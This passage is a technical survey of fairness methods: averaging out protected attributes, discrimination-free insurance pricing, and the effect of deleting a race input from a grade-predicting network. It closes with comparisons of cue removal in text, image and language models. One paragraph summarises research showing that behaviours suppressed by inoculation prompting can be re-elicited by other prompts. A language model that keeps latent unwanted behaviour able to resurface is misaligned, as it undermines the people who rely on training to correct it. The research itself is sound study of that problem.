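Žliobaitė and Custers conclude from the regression argument that a developer needs data on race to build a model without proxy effects, but not to use the model. They point out that this need brings two aims of regulation into conflict, preventing discrimination and minimizing the collection of personal data. Article 10(5) of the European Union's AI Act now provides a narrow exception, which allows developers of high-risk systems to process sensitive personal data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

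### The insurance formula

Insurance researchers have extended the idea from linear regression to models of any shape. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *A Multi-Task Network Approach for Calculating Discrimination-Free Insurance Prices*, start with the best estimate μ(x, a), the expected claims of a customer with permitted features x and protected attribute a. The unaware price is a weighted average of these best estimates:

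μ(x) = Σ μ(x, a) × P(a | x)

The sum runs over all values of a, and P(a | x) is the probability of each value for customers with features x. The unaware model never receives a, but a model that predicts claims well from x has to behave as if it had guessed a in this way. The "discrimination-free" price keeps the best estimates and changes the weights:

μ*(x) = Σ μ(x, a) × P*(a)

P*(a) is the same for every customer. It is usually group a's share of all customers, but other weights are possible, for example to make prices match claims overall.

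In the course-mark example, with x normally distributed, a student with x = 3 has about a 12 percent probability of belonging to group a = 1, so a flexible unaware model subtracts about 12 percent of the 6 points from this student's prediction. For a student with x = 1, the probability is 88 percent, and the model subtracts 88 percent of the 6 points. Averaging out subtracts 50 percent of the 6 points from each student's prediction.

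Lindholm and colleagues simulated 100,000 health insurance policies in which gender was the protected attribute and age and smoking were permitted. Women made up 45 percent of customers but 80 percent of smokers. As a result, the unaware price for smokers closely followed the best estimate for women, and the price for non-smokers followed the best estimate for men. The averaged price gave women a weight of 45 percent for smokers and non-smokers alike. It lost 25 percent more accuracy relative to the best estimate than the unaware price did, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two predicted distributions.

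The size of a proxy effect depends on the customers as well as the product. Lindholm and colleagues point out that two insurers with identical best estimates can have different proxy effects if smoking predicts gender more strongly among one company's customers than among the other's. They also define discrimination narrowly, as the direct use of the attribute or its inference from other features, and exclude disparate impact, so a price that is discrimination-free in this sense can still be much higher on average for one group.

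### Missing and disguised attributes

The formula requires a best estimate for each group, but insurers rarely know the ethnicity of all their customers. Fitting a network only to the customers whose ethnicity is known wastes data, so Lindholm and colleagues propose a multi-task network that uses every policy.

The network takes only the permitted features as input and produces a separate price for each value of the attribute. A second part predicts the probability of each value. The network multiplies the prices by these probabilities and adds them up, which yields the unaware price. Training then reduces three errors:

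- the error of the price for the customer's own group, if the group is known;
- the error in predicting the group, if it is known;
- the error of the unaware price, for every customer.

A policy without a recorded gender still contributes through the last of these. After training, the insurer averages the group prices with fixed weights, so it does not need to know anyone's gender.

With complete data, an ordinary network with gender as an input came slightly closer to the true discrimination-free price than the multi-task network did, with a divergence of 0.17 thousandths against 0.23. When 70 percent of the gender data were missing at random, the ordinary network's divergence rose to 0.55 and the multi-task network's to only 0.30. When 90 percent were missing among smokers aged 45 or under, most of whom were women, the divergences were 0.93 and 0.38. The data were simulated and had three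 features, so these results show that the design can work but not how well it would work on real portfolios.

This architecture removes proxy effects from the price without removing group information from the embeddings. Its shared layers have to support a different price for each group, the training objective doesn't penalize encoding gender, and the averaging happens after the last layer. The Berkeley hypothesis is stronger because it predicts that the embeddings themselves will change.

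*Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (Zhang, Liu and Shi, 2026; first released in 2025) deals with attributes that are present but deliberately inaccurate. To protect privacy, a data collector can change some people's recorded group at random. A trusted third party holds these altered records, receives features and outcomes from the insurer, trains one model for each group and combines the models with fixed weights. Zhang and colleagues provide estimators with statistical guarantees, both for when the third party knows how often the records were changed and for when it does not. The insurer can then charge averaged prices without seeing a customer's race.

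Others use the regression argument to detect proxy effects. An auditor fits an insurer's prices to its rating factors twice, with and without the protected attribute, and compares the weights. In the course-mark example, the weight on x would shift from 5.5 to 4. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, take this test from Pope and Sydnor and show that, for pricing algorithms, the usual formula overstates the uncertainty of the shift because it treats the two estimates as independent. Both regressions use the same prices, so their estimates tend to err in the same direction, and much of the error cancels in the difference.

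The usual formula flagged none of 34 car insurers in Illinois. With the corrected formula, the shift was statistically significant for all 34 and large enough for a formal flag in 16. Huang and Hooker had data only by ZIP code and had to estimate the protected attribute, so they present the results as an illustration, not a verdict on any company.

### What the argument assumes

The worked example assumed that the model had the right form. If it doesn't, the weight on a can compensate for errors unrelated to the group. Suppose one preparatory course raises a student's mark by 10 points and further courses add nothing. Half of group a = 0 took one course and half took three, while half of group a = 1 took none and half took two. Group membership has no effect on marks, but a linear aware model adds 2.5 points for each course and subtracts 2.5 points for belonging to group a = 1, because a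 straight line cannot represent a benefit that stops after one course. Averaging out then removes the 2.5 points attributed to group membership, so the gap in mean predictions falls from 5 points to 2.5, even though the whole gap came from the courses students took.

Flexible models such as neural networks reduce this problem but depend more on overlap, which means that every group contains people with similar features. Averaging out the attribute requires a prediction for each student as if they belonged to the other group. If no one in that group has a similar record, the model has to extrapolate.

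In the course-mark example, suppose x runs from 3 to 5 in group a = 0 and from 0 to 2 in group a = 1. To average the predictions for a student with x = 4, the developer needs a predicted mark for x = 4 and a = 1. A linear model extends its line and predicts 70. A decision tree fitted to group a = 1 can predict only about 62, roughly the highest value it found in that group. The averaged predictions are 73 for the linear model and 69 for the tree, and nothing in the data can show which is better.

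Altenburger and Ho (2019) found this weakness when they examined Pope and Sydnor's method alongside the use of consumer data to target food-safety inspections, a practice they show can disproportionately harm Asian establishments. The method may be of limited use when features are distributed differently across groups, and common machine-learning techniques make the extrapolation worse. The problem is likely to be especially serious for sequence predictors, because a student's full history of courses and grades may have no close match in a small group. The model's prediction for "the same student with another race" then rests on very little evidence. Similarly, Lindholm and colleagues' network can compensate for missing gender records, but not for a portfolio with very few elderly female smokers.

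The outcomes in the training data also have to be sound, although some biased labels are harmless. If the −6a in the example comes from teachers taking 6 points off the marks of group a = 1, averaging out a removes the bias from the gap. Setting a = 0 for everyone is even better, because it predicts the marks that fair teachers would have given.

Bias in x is harder to remove. If teachers also marked down the earlier work of group a = 1, so that its mean x is 1 when it should have been 2, half of the remaining 8-point gap comes from unfair marking. The averaged model still multiplies the recorded x by 4, so its predictions keep that half of the gap.

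Another problem arises when past decisions determine whose outcomes enter the data. A university has grades only for the students it admitted. If it accepted members of group a = 1 only when they had exceptional strengths that the records do not show, those students will do better than their records suggest. The weight on a then rises and may turn positive. *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019) analyzes this kind of selection and calls the result "bias reversal." In the simplest version of its model, greater bias against a group in past decisions makes the trained algorithm favor that group more. Whether the bias reverses or persists depends on how the decisions shape the data and which outcome the algorithm predicts. Averaging out a would remove the group's advantage in the predictions along with c, so this is again the case where removing a proxy effect widens the gap.

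### Why error rates can stay unequal

Even if every assumption holds and no proxy effect exists, a model can identify qualified people less often in one group than in another. Reich (2021), in *Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information*, calls this the "disparate impact of uncertainty". It happens because predictions from incomplete information are less extreme than the outcomes. If the features reflect the differences between groups, each group's predictions fall closer to that group's mean than its outcomes do.

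We can isolate the effect by removing the group term from the course-mark example and adding noise with a standard deviation of 4 points, so that y = 60 + 4x + e. Once x is known, the attribute doesn't help predict y, so the aware, unaware and averaged models are identical. The groups' mean marks are 72 and 64.

In Reich's model, which assumes normal distributions, the expected prediction for a person with outcome y is

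(1 − γ) × group mean + γ × y

where γ is the share of the variance in outcomes within the group that the features explain. Here x contributes a variance of 16 and the noise another 16, so γ is one half. Of the students who will earn a 70, those in group a = 0 receive an average prediction of 71 and those in group a = 1 an average of 67. If a student needs 68 to qualify, these predictions fall on opposite sides of the cutoff.

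| | Group a = 0 | Group a = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Earn 68 or more | 76% | 24% |
| Predicted to earn 68 or more | 84% | 16% |
| TPR | 93% | 45% |
| TNR | 45% | 93% |

The model uses x the same way for everyone and is equally accurate in both groups overall, but it misses more than half of the qualified students in group a = 1 and only 7 percent of those in group a = 0. At Berkeley, the unaware model's rates for White and Chicano/Latino students differed in the same directions, though by much less.

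Reich demonstrates the effect with US survey data, predicting from assets, debt and income whether people would pay their rent, mortgage and utility bills throughout 2014. The model did not use education as an input. At every cutoff, people with at most a high school education were less likely to be classified as creditworthy than better-educated people, both among those who paid all their bills and among those who did not.

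A theorem in the same paper limits the possible remedies. If the groups have different base rates and prediction is uncertain, the lower group's TPR can match or exceed the higher group's only if at least one of two conditions holds. Either the lower group makes up a larger share of those selected than of the truly qualified, or predictions about its members are more reliable than those about the other group. More reliable means that the PPV is at least as high and a larger share of negative predictions are correct.

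Reich favors collecting better information. In a simulation using the same survey, a lender scored the less-educated applicants with many more variables, including details of household finances and food security. The TPR for this group rose substantially at all but the most lenient cutoffs, while the other group's hardly changed. The lender's profits also rose, not counting the cost of collecting the data.

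Averaging out the attribute adds no information about any individual. When c is negative, it can raise the lower group's predictions relative to an aware model's and so select more of that group's members, which may narrow the difference in TPR. But c and the fixed weights determine the size of this adjustment, and the method does not set it to the amount needed to equalize error rates.

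## What deleting an input does to a trained network

Regression theory supports averaging out when a model's features are fixed in advance. A neural network learns its own features, and Jiang and Pardos deleted the race input instead of averaging over it. Their hypothesis requires four things to happen in order:

1. The race input takes up the association between group and grades.
2. The weights on a student's history then need not act as proxies for race.
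3. The embeddings of the history therefore lose group information.
4. Disparities between groups therefore fall.

### Where the group difference goes during training

In a linear regression with enough data, the race weight captures the whole direct difference between groups, but in a network, the race weight and the history weights can share it. Networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts every weight a little to reduce the error. Suppose one feature of the history always matches a student's group. That feature's weight and the race weight then affect the predictions only through their sum. If both start at zero, each update changes them equally, so each ends up with half of the group difference, and deleting race leaves the other half in place.

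Real features are only loosely correlated with the group, so long training would move a linear model towards the regression solution. But the first updates to the grade weights include the proxy effect, because the race weight has not yet grown. Developers often stop training as soon as validation error stops falling, which may be before the proxy effect disappears.

At Berkeley, adding race as an input widened the gap in predicted As between White and African American students, so that input clearly carried some of the association between race and grades. The published results don't show how much of the association stayed in the weights on grades.

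### Why embeddings can keep group information

Even if the history weights stop acting as proxies, the embeddings can still reveal the group. In the course-mark example, removing the proxy effect lowers the weight on earlier grades, x, from 5.5 to 4. A probe that assigns each student to the likelier group is right 84 percent of the time whether it reads 5.5x or 4x, because rescaling x doesn't change how much information it carries about the group. Earlier grades differ between the groups, and the model needs those grades to predict the next one.

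A network can also hold group information that it doesn't use. Suppose one number in the embedding separates the groups, but the final layer gives it a weight of zero. The number then affects no prediction, so removing it would not reduce the training error. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, would gradually shrink the unused number. Jiang and Pardos do not mention such a penalty, and it would not remove the group information in the grades themselves.

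Inoculation prompting, a method for training language models, offers a rough parallel. Researchers train a model on examples of an unwanted behavior together with an instruction that asks for it, then leave out the instruction when they use the model. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that this suppresses the behavior, although traces can still appear in ordinary answers. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that other prompts could bring the behavior back, more strongly when they produced hidden states similar to those in training. The second result is a correlation, based on two behaviors and one family of models. Still, both papers suggest that tying a pattern to an extra input can make it less visible without erasing it.

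Complete erasure would not produce equal error rates either. Predictions from embeddings with no group information would satisfy demographic parity, and no useful predictor can satisfy both demographic parity and equalized odds when base rates differ. Partial erasure could narrow or widen the gaps in error rates, because a proxy effect sometimes helps the group with the weaker records.

### The bias that training leaves open

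Deletion causes another problem, which would arise even if the embeddings changed exactly as hoped. Each gate in an LSTM applies the logistic function, σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), to a sum of four terms:

gate = σ(history term + recurrent term + race weight + bias)

The history term comes from the current semester's input, and the recurrent term comes from the previous hidden state. The bias is a constant learned during training. With one-hot coding, the race term is the weight for the student's category.

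During training, the race weight and the bias always appear together. Adding 2 to the bias and subtracting 2 from every race weight changes no gate and no prediction, so the data determine only the sum of the bias and the race weight. After deletion, only the bias remains, and its value is partly arbitrary. Statisticians usually avoid this problem by representing one category with a row of zeros instead of giving it its own position in the code.

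The effect is easy to calculate in a logistic model, which applies σ to a single sum. Suppose the fitted race weight and bias term add up to −0.2 for group 1 and 0.8 for group 2. A student whose history term is 0 then has a predicted chance of an A of 45 percent in group 1 and 69 percent in group 2. All three models below make these predictions when they receive the group as an input.

| Bias | Race weight, group 1 | Race weight, group 2 | Neutral history after deletion |
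|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 50% |
| 2 | −2.2 | −1.2 | 88% |
| 0.3 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 57% |

A slight penalty on the squares of the race weights, but not on the bias, selects the last row, because its race weights are the smallest that fit. Without a penalty, the outcome depends on the starting values. The bias applies to everyone and each race weight to only one group, so each step of plain gradient descent changes the bias by the sum of the changes in the two race weights. If all three start at zero, the bias ends at 0.2, and the neutral student gets 55 percent after deletion. If the bias starts at 1 and the race weights at zero, the bias ends at about 0.53, and the student gets 63 percent.

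If the Berkeley developers coded other attributes, such as gender or entry status, the same way, deleting those inputs would have added more arbitrary constants.

### How a shifted bias could produce the Berkeley result

With a bias of 2, deleting race adds 2.2 to the sum for everyone in group 1 and 1.2 for everyone in group 2. For a group 1 student with a history term of −1, the predicted chance of an A rises from 23 percent to 73 percent. With a cutoff of 50 percent, many students in both groups move from a negative to a positive prediction, which raises the TPR and lowers the TNR.

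Predictions can rise in every group, but only if the bias is larger than every group's fitted sum, which means that all the race weights are negative. With a bias of 0.3, predictions would rise in group 1 and fall in group 2.

The effect of deleting race is harder to predict in an LSTM, because race enters every gate in every semester. For example, if the gate that controls how much old memory to keep normally has a sum of 1, it keeps 73 percent each semester. If deletion raises the sum to 2, it keeps 88 percent. After six semesters, 47 percent of the original memory remains instead of 15 percent, so the first semester contributes about three times as much as it did in training. This can change the ranking of students as well as the general level of the predictions, and it can affect groups differently if their records differ.

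This is one possible explanation for why TPR rose and TNR fell in all the Berkeley groups, but Jiang and Pardos did not test it. A researcher with access to the trained network could test it without retraining. In each gate, the researcher would add a constant to all the race weights so that they average zero across students, then subtract the same constant from the bias. This would not change the aware model's predictions. If deleting race then no longer caused overestimation, the arbitrary bias was probably responsible. The linear student model that Hounzinhin and colleagues tested does not have this problem, because its group variable already averages zero.

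### Five ways to withhold an attribute

Researchers who explain a model's predictions face the same problem, since they often remove an input to see how much it matters. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) compares their methods for removing inputs. Several of these methods apply to protected attributes, and different methods give different predictions for the same person.

The table shows the results for a student with x = 3 in the course-mark example, assuming that each model fits the data perfectly. The aware model predicts 72 if the student is in group a = 0 and 66 if the student is in group a = 1.

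| Method | What the model receives | Has it met this in training? | Predicted mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros in a full one-hot code | No category | No | Arbitrary |
| Fixed reference value | a = 0 for everyone | Yes, but only with histories from that group | 72 |
| "Unknown" category | A separate code | Yes, if some people declined to answer | Depends on who declined |
| Random masking | A code for "missing" | Yes, for people chosen at random | 71.3 |
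| Averaging out | Each group's code in turn | Yes, but some combinations with histories may be rare | 69 |

Random masking hides the attribute in a random share of the training examples. The network can then learn that zeros mean "missing", so its response no longer depends on an arbitrary bias. *Explaining by Removing* proves that when the attribute is missing, the best possible network trained this way averages its predictions over the groups, weighting each group by its probability given the other inputs. A flexible unaware model does the same, which is why the student in the table gets 71.3.

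Random masking therefore lets the network handle the missing input but restores the proxy effect. It also makes embeddings less likely to shed group information, because when race is hidden in training, the network predicts better if it can infer race from the history. The proof requires masking that is independent of the data. If developers hid race mainly for students with low grades, the "missing" code would become a sign of low grades.

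A developer can also train with the extra input first and without it at the end. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) placed web addresses in front of the documents used to train language models, then removed the addresses in the last phase so the models would work without them. The method outperformed standard training and was up to 33 percent faster. For a protected attribute such as race, however, a long final phase would have the same drawback as random masking, because training the network to predict without race again rewards it for using proxies.

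Training with an extra input can also have little effect once that input is removed. In tests on artificial text, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that models trained with metadata predicted the next token no better than models trained without it, unless the metadata-trained models also received it at prediction. Average prediction error doesn't measure whether the embeddings changed, but it gives no evidence here that the rest of the model learned to predict better.

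Averaging out gives every group the same fixed weights, so it avoids both the arbitrary bias and the guess about the student's group. In a nonlinear network, the developer has to average the final predictions. Averaging the race weights inside the gates generally gives a different answer, because the average of the logistic function at two inputs is usually not its value at the average input. For the same reason, centering the race weights would make deletion milder but not equivalent to averaging out. *FairViT* (2024) uses a related approach for images. It trains adaptive masks with a protected attribute and, when the attribute is unavailable, computes a weighted sum within the masking.

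### Models that let people decline

The Berkeley data had an "unknown" category, "Decline to State". Assigning every student to it would have given the network an input whose weight had been fitted during training. However, the predictions would have treated every student like those who had declined, who may differ from the rest.

*I Prefer Not To Say* (Leemann, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2022) shows how a missing answer can count against people. In its example, three customers of a health insurer live in the same state and have the same plan. Two share a fitness score and have treatment costs of $3,000 and $5,000. The third declines to share one and has costs of $64,000. A model trained on these records would predict $64,000 for the next such customer who declines.

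The remedy adds a copy of each complete record with the optional value removed. Three records now lack a fitness score, and their average cost is $24,000, which is what a model that never used the score would predict. With several optional features, the method removes values at random instead of listing every combination of missing values.

Leemann and colleagues tested this on eight real datasets. In the COMPAS data, the optional feature was a defendant's number of prior offenses. Among people with this value missing, a model without the feature predicted the favorable outcome for 51 percent. An ordinary model that filled the gaps with zeros did so for 33 percent, and the remedy raised this to 51 percent. The researchers created the gaps by deleting values with a probability that depended on the value, so the size of the penalty partly reflects their setup. The number of prior offenses is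 also not a protected attribute. The remedy prevents a model from penalizing people for a missing value, but it doesn't remove the proxy effects of the unaware model.

*Participatory Personalization in Classification* (Joren, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) describes "participatory systems", which let patients decline to report attributes such as sex, age or HIV status. These systems keep a second model, trained without these attributes, for patients who report nothing, so no model has to predict with an empty input. People who decline are guaranteed an expected accuracy at least as high as the second model would give them.

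Guessing a missing attribute can leave the person who withheld it worse off, even if every guess is right. In an example with 101 patients, a model that uses sex and age makes 24 errors, all on older women. A model without these attributes makes 50 errors, none on older women. An older woman who withholds her sex and age is therefore worse off if the system correctly guesses her group and applies the first model than if it applies the second.

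Joren and colleagues also tested guessing in six clinical prediction tasks by filling in each patient's attributes from similar patients. For logistic regression models with a separate code for each combination of attributes, guessing raised the overall error in five tasks, by less than 1 percentage point in four of them. In the fifth, predicting deaths in intensive care with HIV status and age group as attributes, the error rate rose from 20.7 to 29.4 percent, 7.7 points higher than that of a model trained without either attribute. In the sixth task, on sleep apnea, guessing lowered the error by 1.4 points.

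A model can thus do worse without its usual inputs than a model that never had them, and the size of the loss varies widely. The participatory guarantee covers only accuracy, so the gaps between groups may be no smaller than in the unaware model.

### Designs that press embeddings to drop the attribute

Training does penalize group information in the embeddings of some networks. Many of these are autoencoders, in which an encoder compresses the input into an embedding and a decoder reconstructs the input from it. If the decoder also receives the protected attribute, the embedding doesn't need to contain it. A penalty on the information in the embedding then pushes the encoder to leave the attribute out.

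Louizos, Swersky and colleagues (2015), in *The Variational Fair Autoencoder*, gave the attribute to both the encoder and the decoder and pushed the embeddings towards the same distribution for every group. They found that this could fail when the attribute correlated with the label, because training the embeddings to predict the label could bring group information back in. Grade prediction has the same difficulty, since grades correlate with race.

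They therefore added a second penalty, maximum mean discrepancy, on differences between the groups' distributions of embeddings. They tested it on 147,473 patient records, with hospital admission as the label and age as the protected attribute. Without the second penalty, both a linear and a nonlinear classifier could detect age group from the embeddings. With it, only the nonlinear classifier did better than chance. The test is a poor measure of any loss in accuracy, because only 15 percent of patients were admitted and all the models appeared to predict "no admission" for everyone.

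The encoder in this design still needs the attribute at prediction. Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training*, removed that requirement by giving the attribute only to the decoder. Their method starts from an identity for mutual information, I, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. For an embedding z, computed from the input x alone, and an attribute c,

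I(z, c) = I(z, x) − I(z, x | c)

The first term on the right is all the information the embedding contains about the input. The second is the information it adds about the input for someone who already knows the attribute. Suppose an embedding contains 3 bits of information about a student's history, and 1 of them only identifies the group. Someone who knows the group learns only the other 2 bits from the embedding, so the group information is 3 − 2 = 1 bit. Removing that bit reduces the first term to 2 and leaves the second at 2, so the group information falls to zero.

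These quantities are hard to compute exactly, so training uses an upper bound on the group information. The objective has three parts:

- predict the label from the embedding;
- reconstruct the input from the embedding and the attribute;
- keep the total information in the embedding low.

Encoding group information does not improve the reconstruction, because the decoder already has the attribute, but it does add to the compression penalty. The network therefore keeps this information only if it improves label prediction enough to offset the penalty. After training, the developer discards the decoder. The encoder and the label predictor never received the attribute, so neither has to work with an empty input or a bias left over from a deleted one. The Berkeley LSTM, by contrast, supplied race directly to the grade predictor, and its objective for this test included neither a reconstruction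 term nor a penalty on information in the embeddings.

Moyer and colleagues tried the design on census records for 45,222 people, with gender as the protected attribute and an income above $50,000 as the label. A classifier trained afterwards on the embeddings identified gender in 77.6 percent of cases, compared with 88.2 percent for embeddings from the variational fair autoencoder. Always guessing the larger group would have been right 67.5 percent of the time, so the classifier's advantage over that baseline was about half as large with the new design as with the autoencoder. Both designs predicted income with 84.2 percent accuracy. On a credit dataset of 1,000 people, the methods performed about equally.

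## Experiments that drop or average out a cue in other models

Deleting an input from a trained network can shift its predictions arbitrarily, and averaging over the input's possible values should avoid this. Nobody appears to have compared the two methods on student grades, but researchers have tried similar designs on text, photographs and language models. Each design gives the network a cue in training and removes it afterwards. The cue may be a protected attribute or something else, such as a web address or an instruction.

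### A text classifier with an encoder for each group

In *Balancing out Bias*, Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021) tested a text classifier that processes a text partly according to its writer's group. A pretrained network turns each text into a vector of numbers, which stays fixed throughout the experiment. A small network called the shared encoder processes this vector for every writer, and each group also has its own encoder. For a writer in group 1, the model joins the outputs of the shared encoder and group 1's encoder and passes them to a final classifier. It is called the "gated model" because the group label acts as a gate that lets through the output of only one group's encoder.

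The developer withholds the group by giving every group's encoder the same weight. With two groups, the final classifier receives the shared output and the mean of the two group-specific outputs. This only approximates averaging out the group, because the network averages these internal outputs rather than its final predictions.

The researchers used two datasets. One contains 100,000 training tweets, each labeled happy or sad based on an emoji that has been removed from the text. Each tweet's "race" label depends on whether its language resembles African American English or Standard American English. The training set is deliberately skewed so that happy tweets in African American English and sad tweets in Standard American English make up 40 percent each, and the other two combinations make up 10 percent each. A model could therefore classify 80 percent of the training tweets correctly from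 dialect alone.

The other dataset contains about 396,000 biographies from the web. The model predicts which of 28 professions a person has, and the protected attribute is gender. This dataset has a real imbalance, with far more women in some professions than in others.

Han and colleagues measure fairness by the gap in true positive rate (TPR) between two groups. For each label, they calculate the difference between the groups in the share of texts the model classifies correctly. They then combine these differences into a root mean square, which gives large gaps more weight. For the tweets, this covers both TPR and the true negative rate (TNR). All figures below are averages over five training runs, with accuracy in percent and gaps in percentage points.

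| Model | Needs the group at prediction | Tweets: accuracy | Tweets: gap | Biographies: accuracy | Biographies: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware | No | 71.6 | 31.0 | 82.3 | 16.0 |
| Gated, true group | Yes | 64.8 | 65.2 | 82.4 | 19.2 |
| Gated, equal averaging | No | 72.7 | 30.2 | 80.8 | 11.6 |
| Gated, tuned averaging | Yes | 73.5 | 7.1 | 80.5 | 11.1 |
| Unaware, balanced training | No | 74.0 | 21.5 | 79.4 | 9.7 |
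| Adversarial training | No | 74.3 | 22.2 | 81.1 | 12.7 |

Giving the model the true group more than doubled the gap on the tweets. If the test tweets are split equally among the four combinations of sentiment and dialect and the errors are symmetrical, the model correctly classified about 97 percent of happy tweets in African American English and 32 percent of those in Standard American English. Accuracy also fell, which suggests that the skew does not carry over to the test tweets.

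Only the equal-averaging version of the gated model predicts without the group label. Its results are in an appendix row labeled "soft 0.5", which matches equal weights for two groups. On the biographies, its gap was 11.6 points, compared with 16.0 for the unaware model, and its accuracy was 1.5 points lower. Adversarial training gave a slightly larger gap and slightly higher accuracy than equal averaging. Regression theory predicts some loss of accuracy when the test data contain the same group differences as the training data, as they do here because Han and colleagues split the biographies at random.

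On the tweets, equal averaging undid the harm from supplying race but left the gap less than 1 point below the unaware model's 31 points. Most of that gap doesn't seem to come from the skew. Balanced training gives the four combinations equal total weight, so dialect no longer predicts sentiment, but a gap of 21.5 points remained. By this comparison, the skew accounts for roughly 10 of the 31 points. The rest may come from the fixed text vectors, which could represent sentiment less well in one dialect than in the other.

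It is unclear why equal averaging missed those 10 points. The shared encoder may have learned part of the association between dialect and sentiment, which gradient descent does not prevent. The final classifier may also have responded badly to a blend of two encoders' outputs, because it received only one at a time in training.

The smallest gap in the table, 7.1 points, comes from a model that is given each author's group. Han and colleagues searched for the encoder weights that minimized the gap on a separate development set, subject to a minimum accuracy. On the tweets, the selected weights nearly swapped the group labels. The opposite group's encoder received 64 percent of the weight for authors in one group and 99 percent for authors in the other. The tuned model thus compensates for a bias by treating the groups differently, which is the opposite of withholding the attribute. On the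 biographies, tuning narrowed the gap by only half a point more than equal averaging did.

Giving the model race as an input was not harmful in itself. With balanced training data and the true group supplied, the gated model reached 74.9 percent accuracy on the tweets and a gap of 13.8 points, both better than with balanced training alone. Enlarging the unaware model by a similar amount changed little, so the extra parameters don't explain the improvement.

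Han and colleagues found that weighting men and women equally hardly changed the gap on the biographies, from 16.0 to 15.6 points, while balancing men and women within each profession reduced it to 9.7, the figure in the table. Balancing within each outcome removes the association between group and outcome, which equal group weights leave intact. This difference may help explain a result from Berkeley, where weighting racial groups equally did not narrow the gaps.

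Since the text vectors never change, these experiments test only the layers above them. They can't show whether training with a protected attribute changes how a network represents the text.

### An image classifier with an output layer for each group

In *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition*, Wang, Qinami and colleagues (2019) trained the whole network, but on images. Their main benchmark uses color in place of a protected attribute and has 50,000 small training images in ten object classes. In five classes, 95 percent of the images are in color and the rest are in grayscale, and the other five classes have the opposite proportions. Every test image appears once in color and once in grayscale, so color does not help predict the class at test time.

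An ordinary network classified 89.0 percent of the color test images correctly, while a network trained only on grayscale images classified 93.0 percent correctly. The ordinary network had learned to use color as evidence for the five classes that were mostly in color.

The proposed remedy, "domain-independent" training, gives the network a shared body and two output layers, one for color and one for grayscale. A color image in training updates the shared body and the color layer but not the grayscale layer. At prediction, the network adds the two layers' scores for each class and predicts the class with the highest total, so it doesn't need a label for whether the image is in color.

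Adding the scores cancels the skew. Suppose class A's images are mostly in color and class B's are mostly in grayscale. Among the color images, A outnumbers B by 4,750 to 250, or 19 to 1, so the color layer learns to favor A by that ratio when an image is unclear. The grayscale layer learns to favor B by the same ratio. The scores are logarithmic, so adding them multiplies the ratios, and 19 × 1/19 is 1, which favors neither class. The ratios cancel completely only because the benchmark's skew is equally strong in both directions.

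Wang and colleagues also used CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, with gender as the protected attribute. The network recognizes attributes such as smiling, and on average, 80 percent of the faces with a given attribute belong to one gender. The score is mean average precision, which measures how well the network ranks faces with an attribute above faces without it. They weighted it so that men and women with each attribute count equally.

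| Method | Objects: accuracy (%) | Faces: weighted average precision (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88.5 | 74.7 |
| Domain-independent, only the true group's layer | 88.9 | 73.8 |
| Domain-independent, scores added | 92.0 | 76.3 |
| Oversampling of rare combinations | 89.1 | 77.6 |
| Adversarial training | 83.8–84.1 | 71.9 |

On both tasks, the same trained network did better when it ignored the group and combined the layers than when it used only the known group's layer. On the object task, this held even after the researchers corrected the outputs for how common each class was in training. They explain that each layer was trained on few examples of some classes, such as the 250 color images of a mostly grayscale class, and that the other layer can make up for this.

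The added scores also split the predictions much more evenly between color and grayscale images. With the ordinary network, an average of 57 percent of the images assigned to a class came from whichever version was more common among them. With domain-independent training, the figure was 50.4 percent.

On the face images, domain-independent training improved validation results for 24 of the 34 attributes, including every attribute for which more than 80 percent of the positive images showed one gender. When the skew was smaller, the harm from training each output layer on fewer examples could outweigh the benefit. Oversampling, which uses gender only to decide how often each training image appears, performed better overall than domain-independent training.

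This evidence comes from images, and the tests favor averaging more than a test of grade prediction would. In both, a network scores better if it ignores the group, because the tests use balanced images or weights. At Berkeley, the groups' grades still differed in the test semester, so removing a proxy effect could lower accuracy, as it did for the biographies.

Small groups are another obstacle. Domain-independent training had two groups with 25,000 images each, whereas some racial groups at Berkeley were tiny, so an output layer for one of them would have very little data to learn from. *Fair Visual Recognition in Limited Data Regime using Self-Supervision and Self-Distillation* (2021) reports that bias-reduction methods work much less well when training data are scarce. Success on one benchmark also may not carry over to others. *MEDFAIR* (2022), a large comparison on medical images, found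 that none of the bias-reduction methods it tested was significantly better than ordinary training.

### Web addresses in language-model training

The gated text classifier and the image classifier never received an empty input, because both always combined the parts for each group. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* directly measured the effect of removing a cue from a language model's input. It compared several schedules for including and removing web addresses while training a model with 1.6 billion parameters. The table gives the model's average score on ten tests of knowledge and reasoning, all run without addresses.

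| Addresses in training | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 55.7 |
| On every document | 50.3 |
| On 90 percent of documents, mixed throughout | 56.4 |
| On every document for the first 90 percent of training, then none | 56.7 |

A model that had always received the address in training lost 5.4 points when the address was missing. On one set of science questions, its score fell from 42.7 to 28.8 percent. The loss disappeared when a tenth of the training was done without addresses. Final phases without addresses worked best when they made up 10 to 20 percent of training. The researchers trained each model only once, so the difference of 0.3 points between the last two rows means little, but the loss in the second row is much larger.

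This is the closest parallel to the poor results at Berkeley, where the network had also never been trained without its cue. It suggests that a short period of such training could have fixed the predictions. It is not evidence about fairness, because nobody measured whether the texts' representations lost information about their source.

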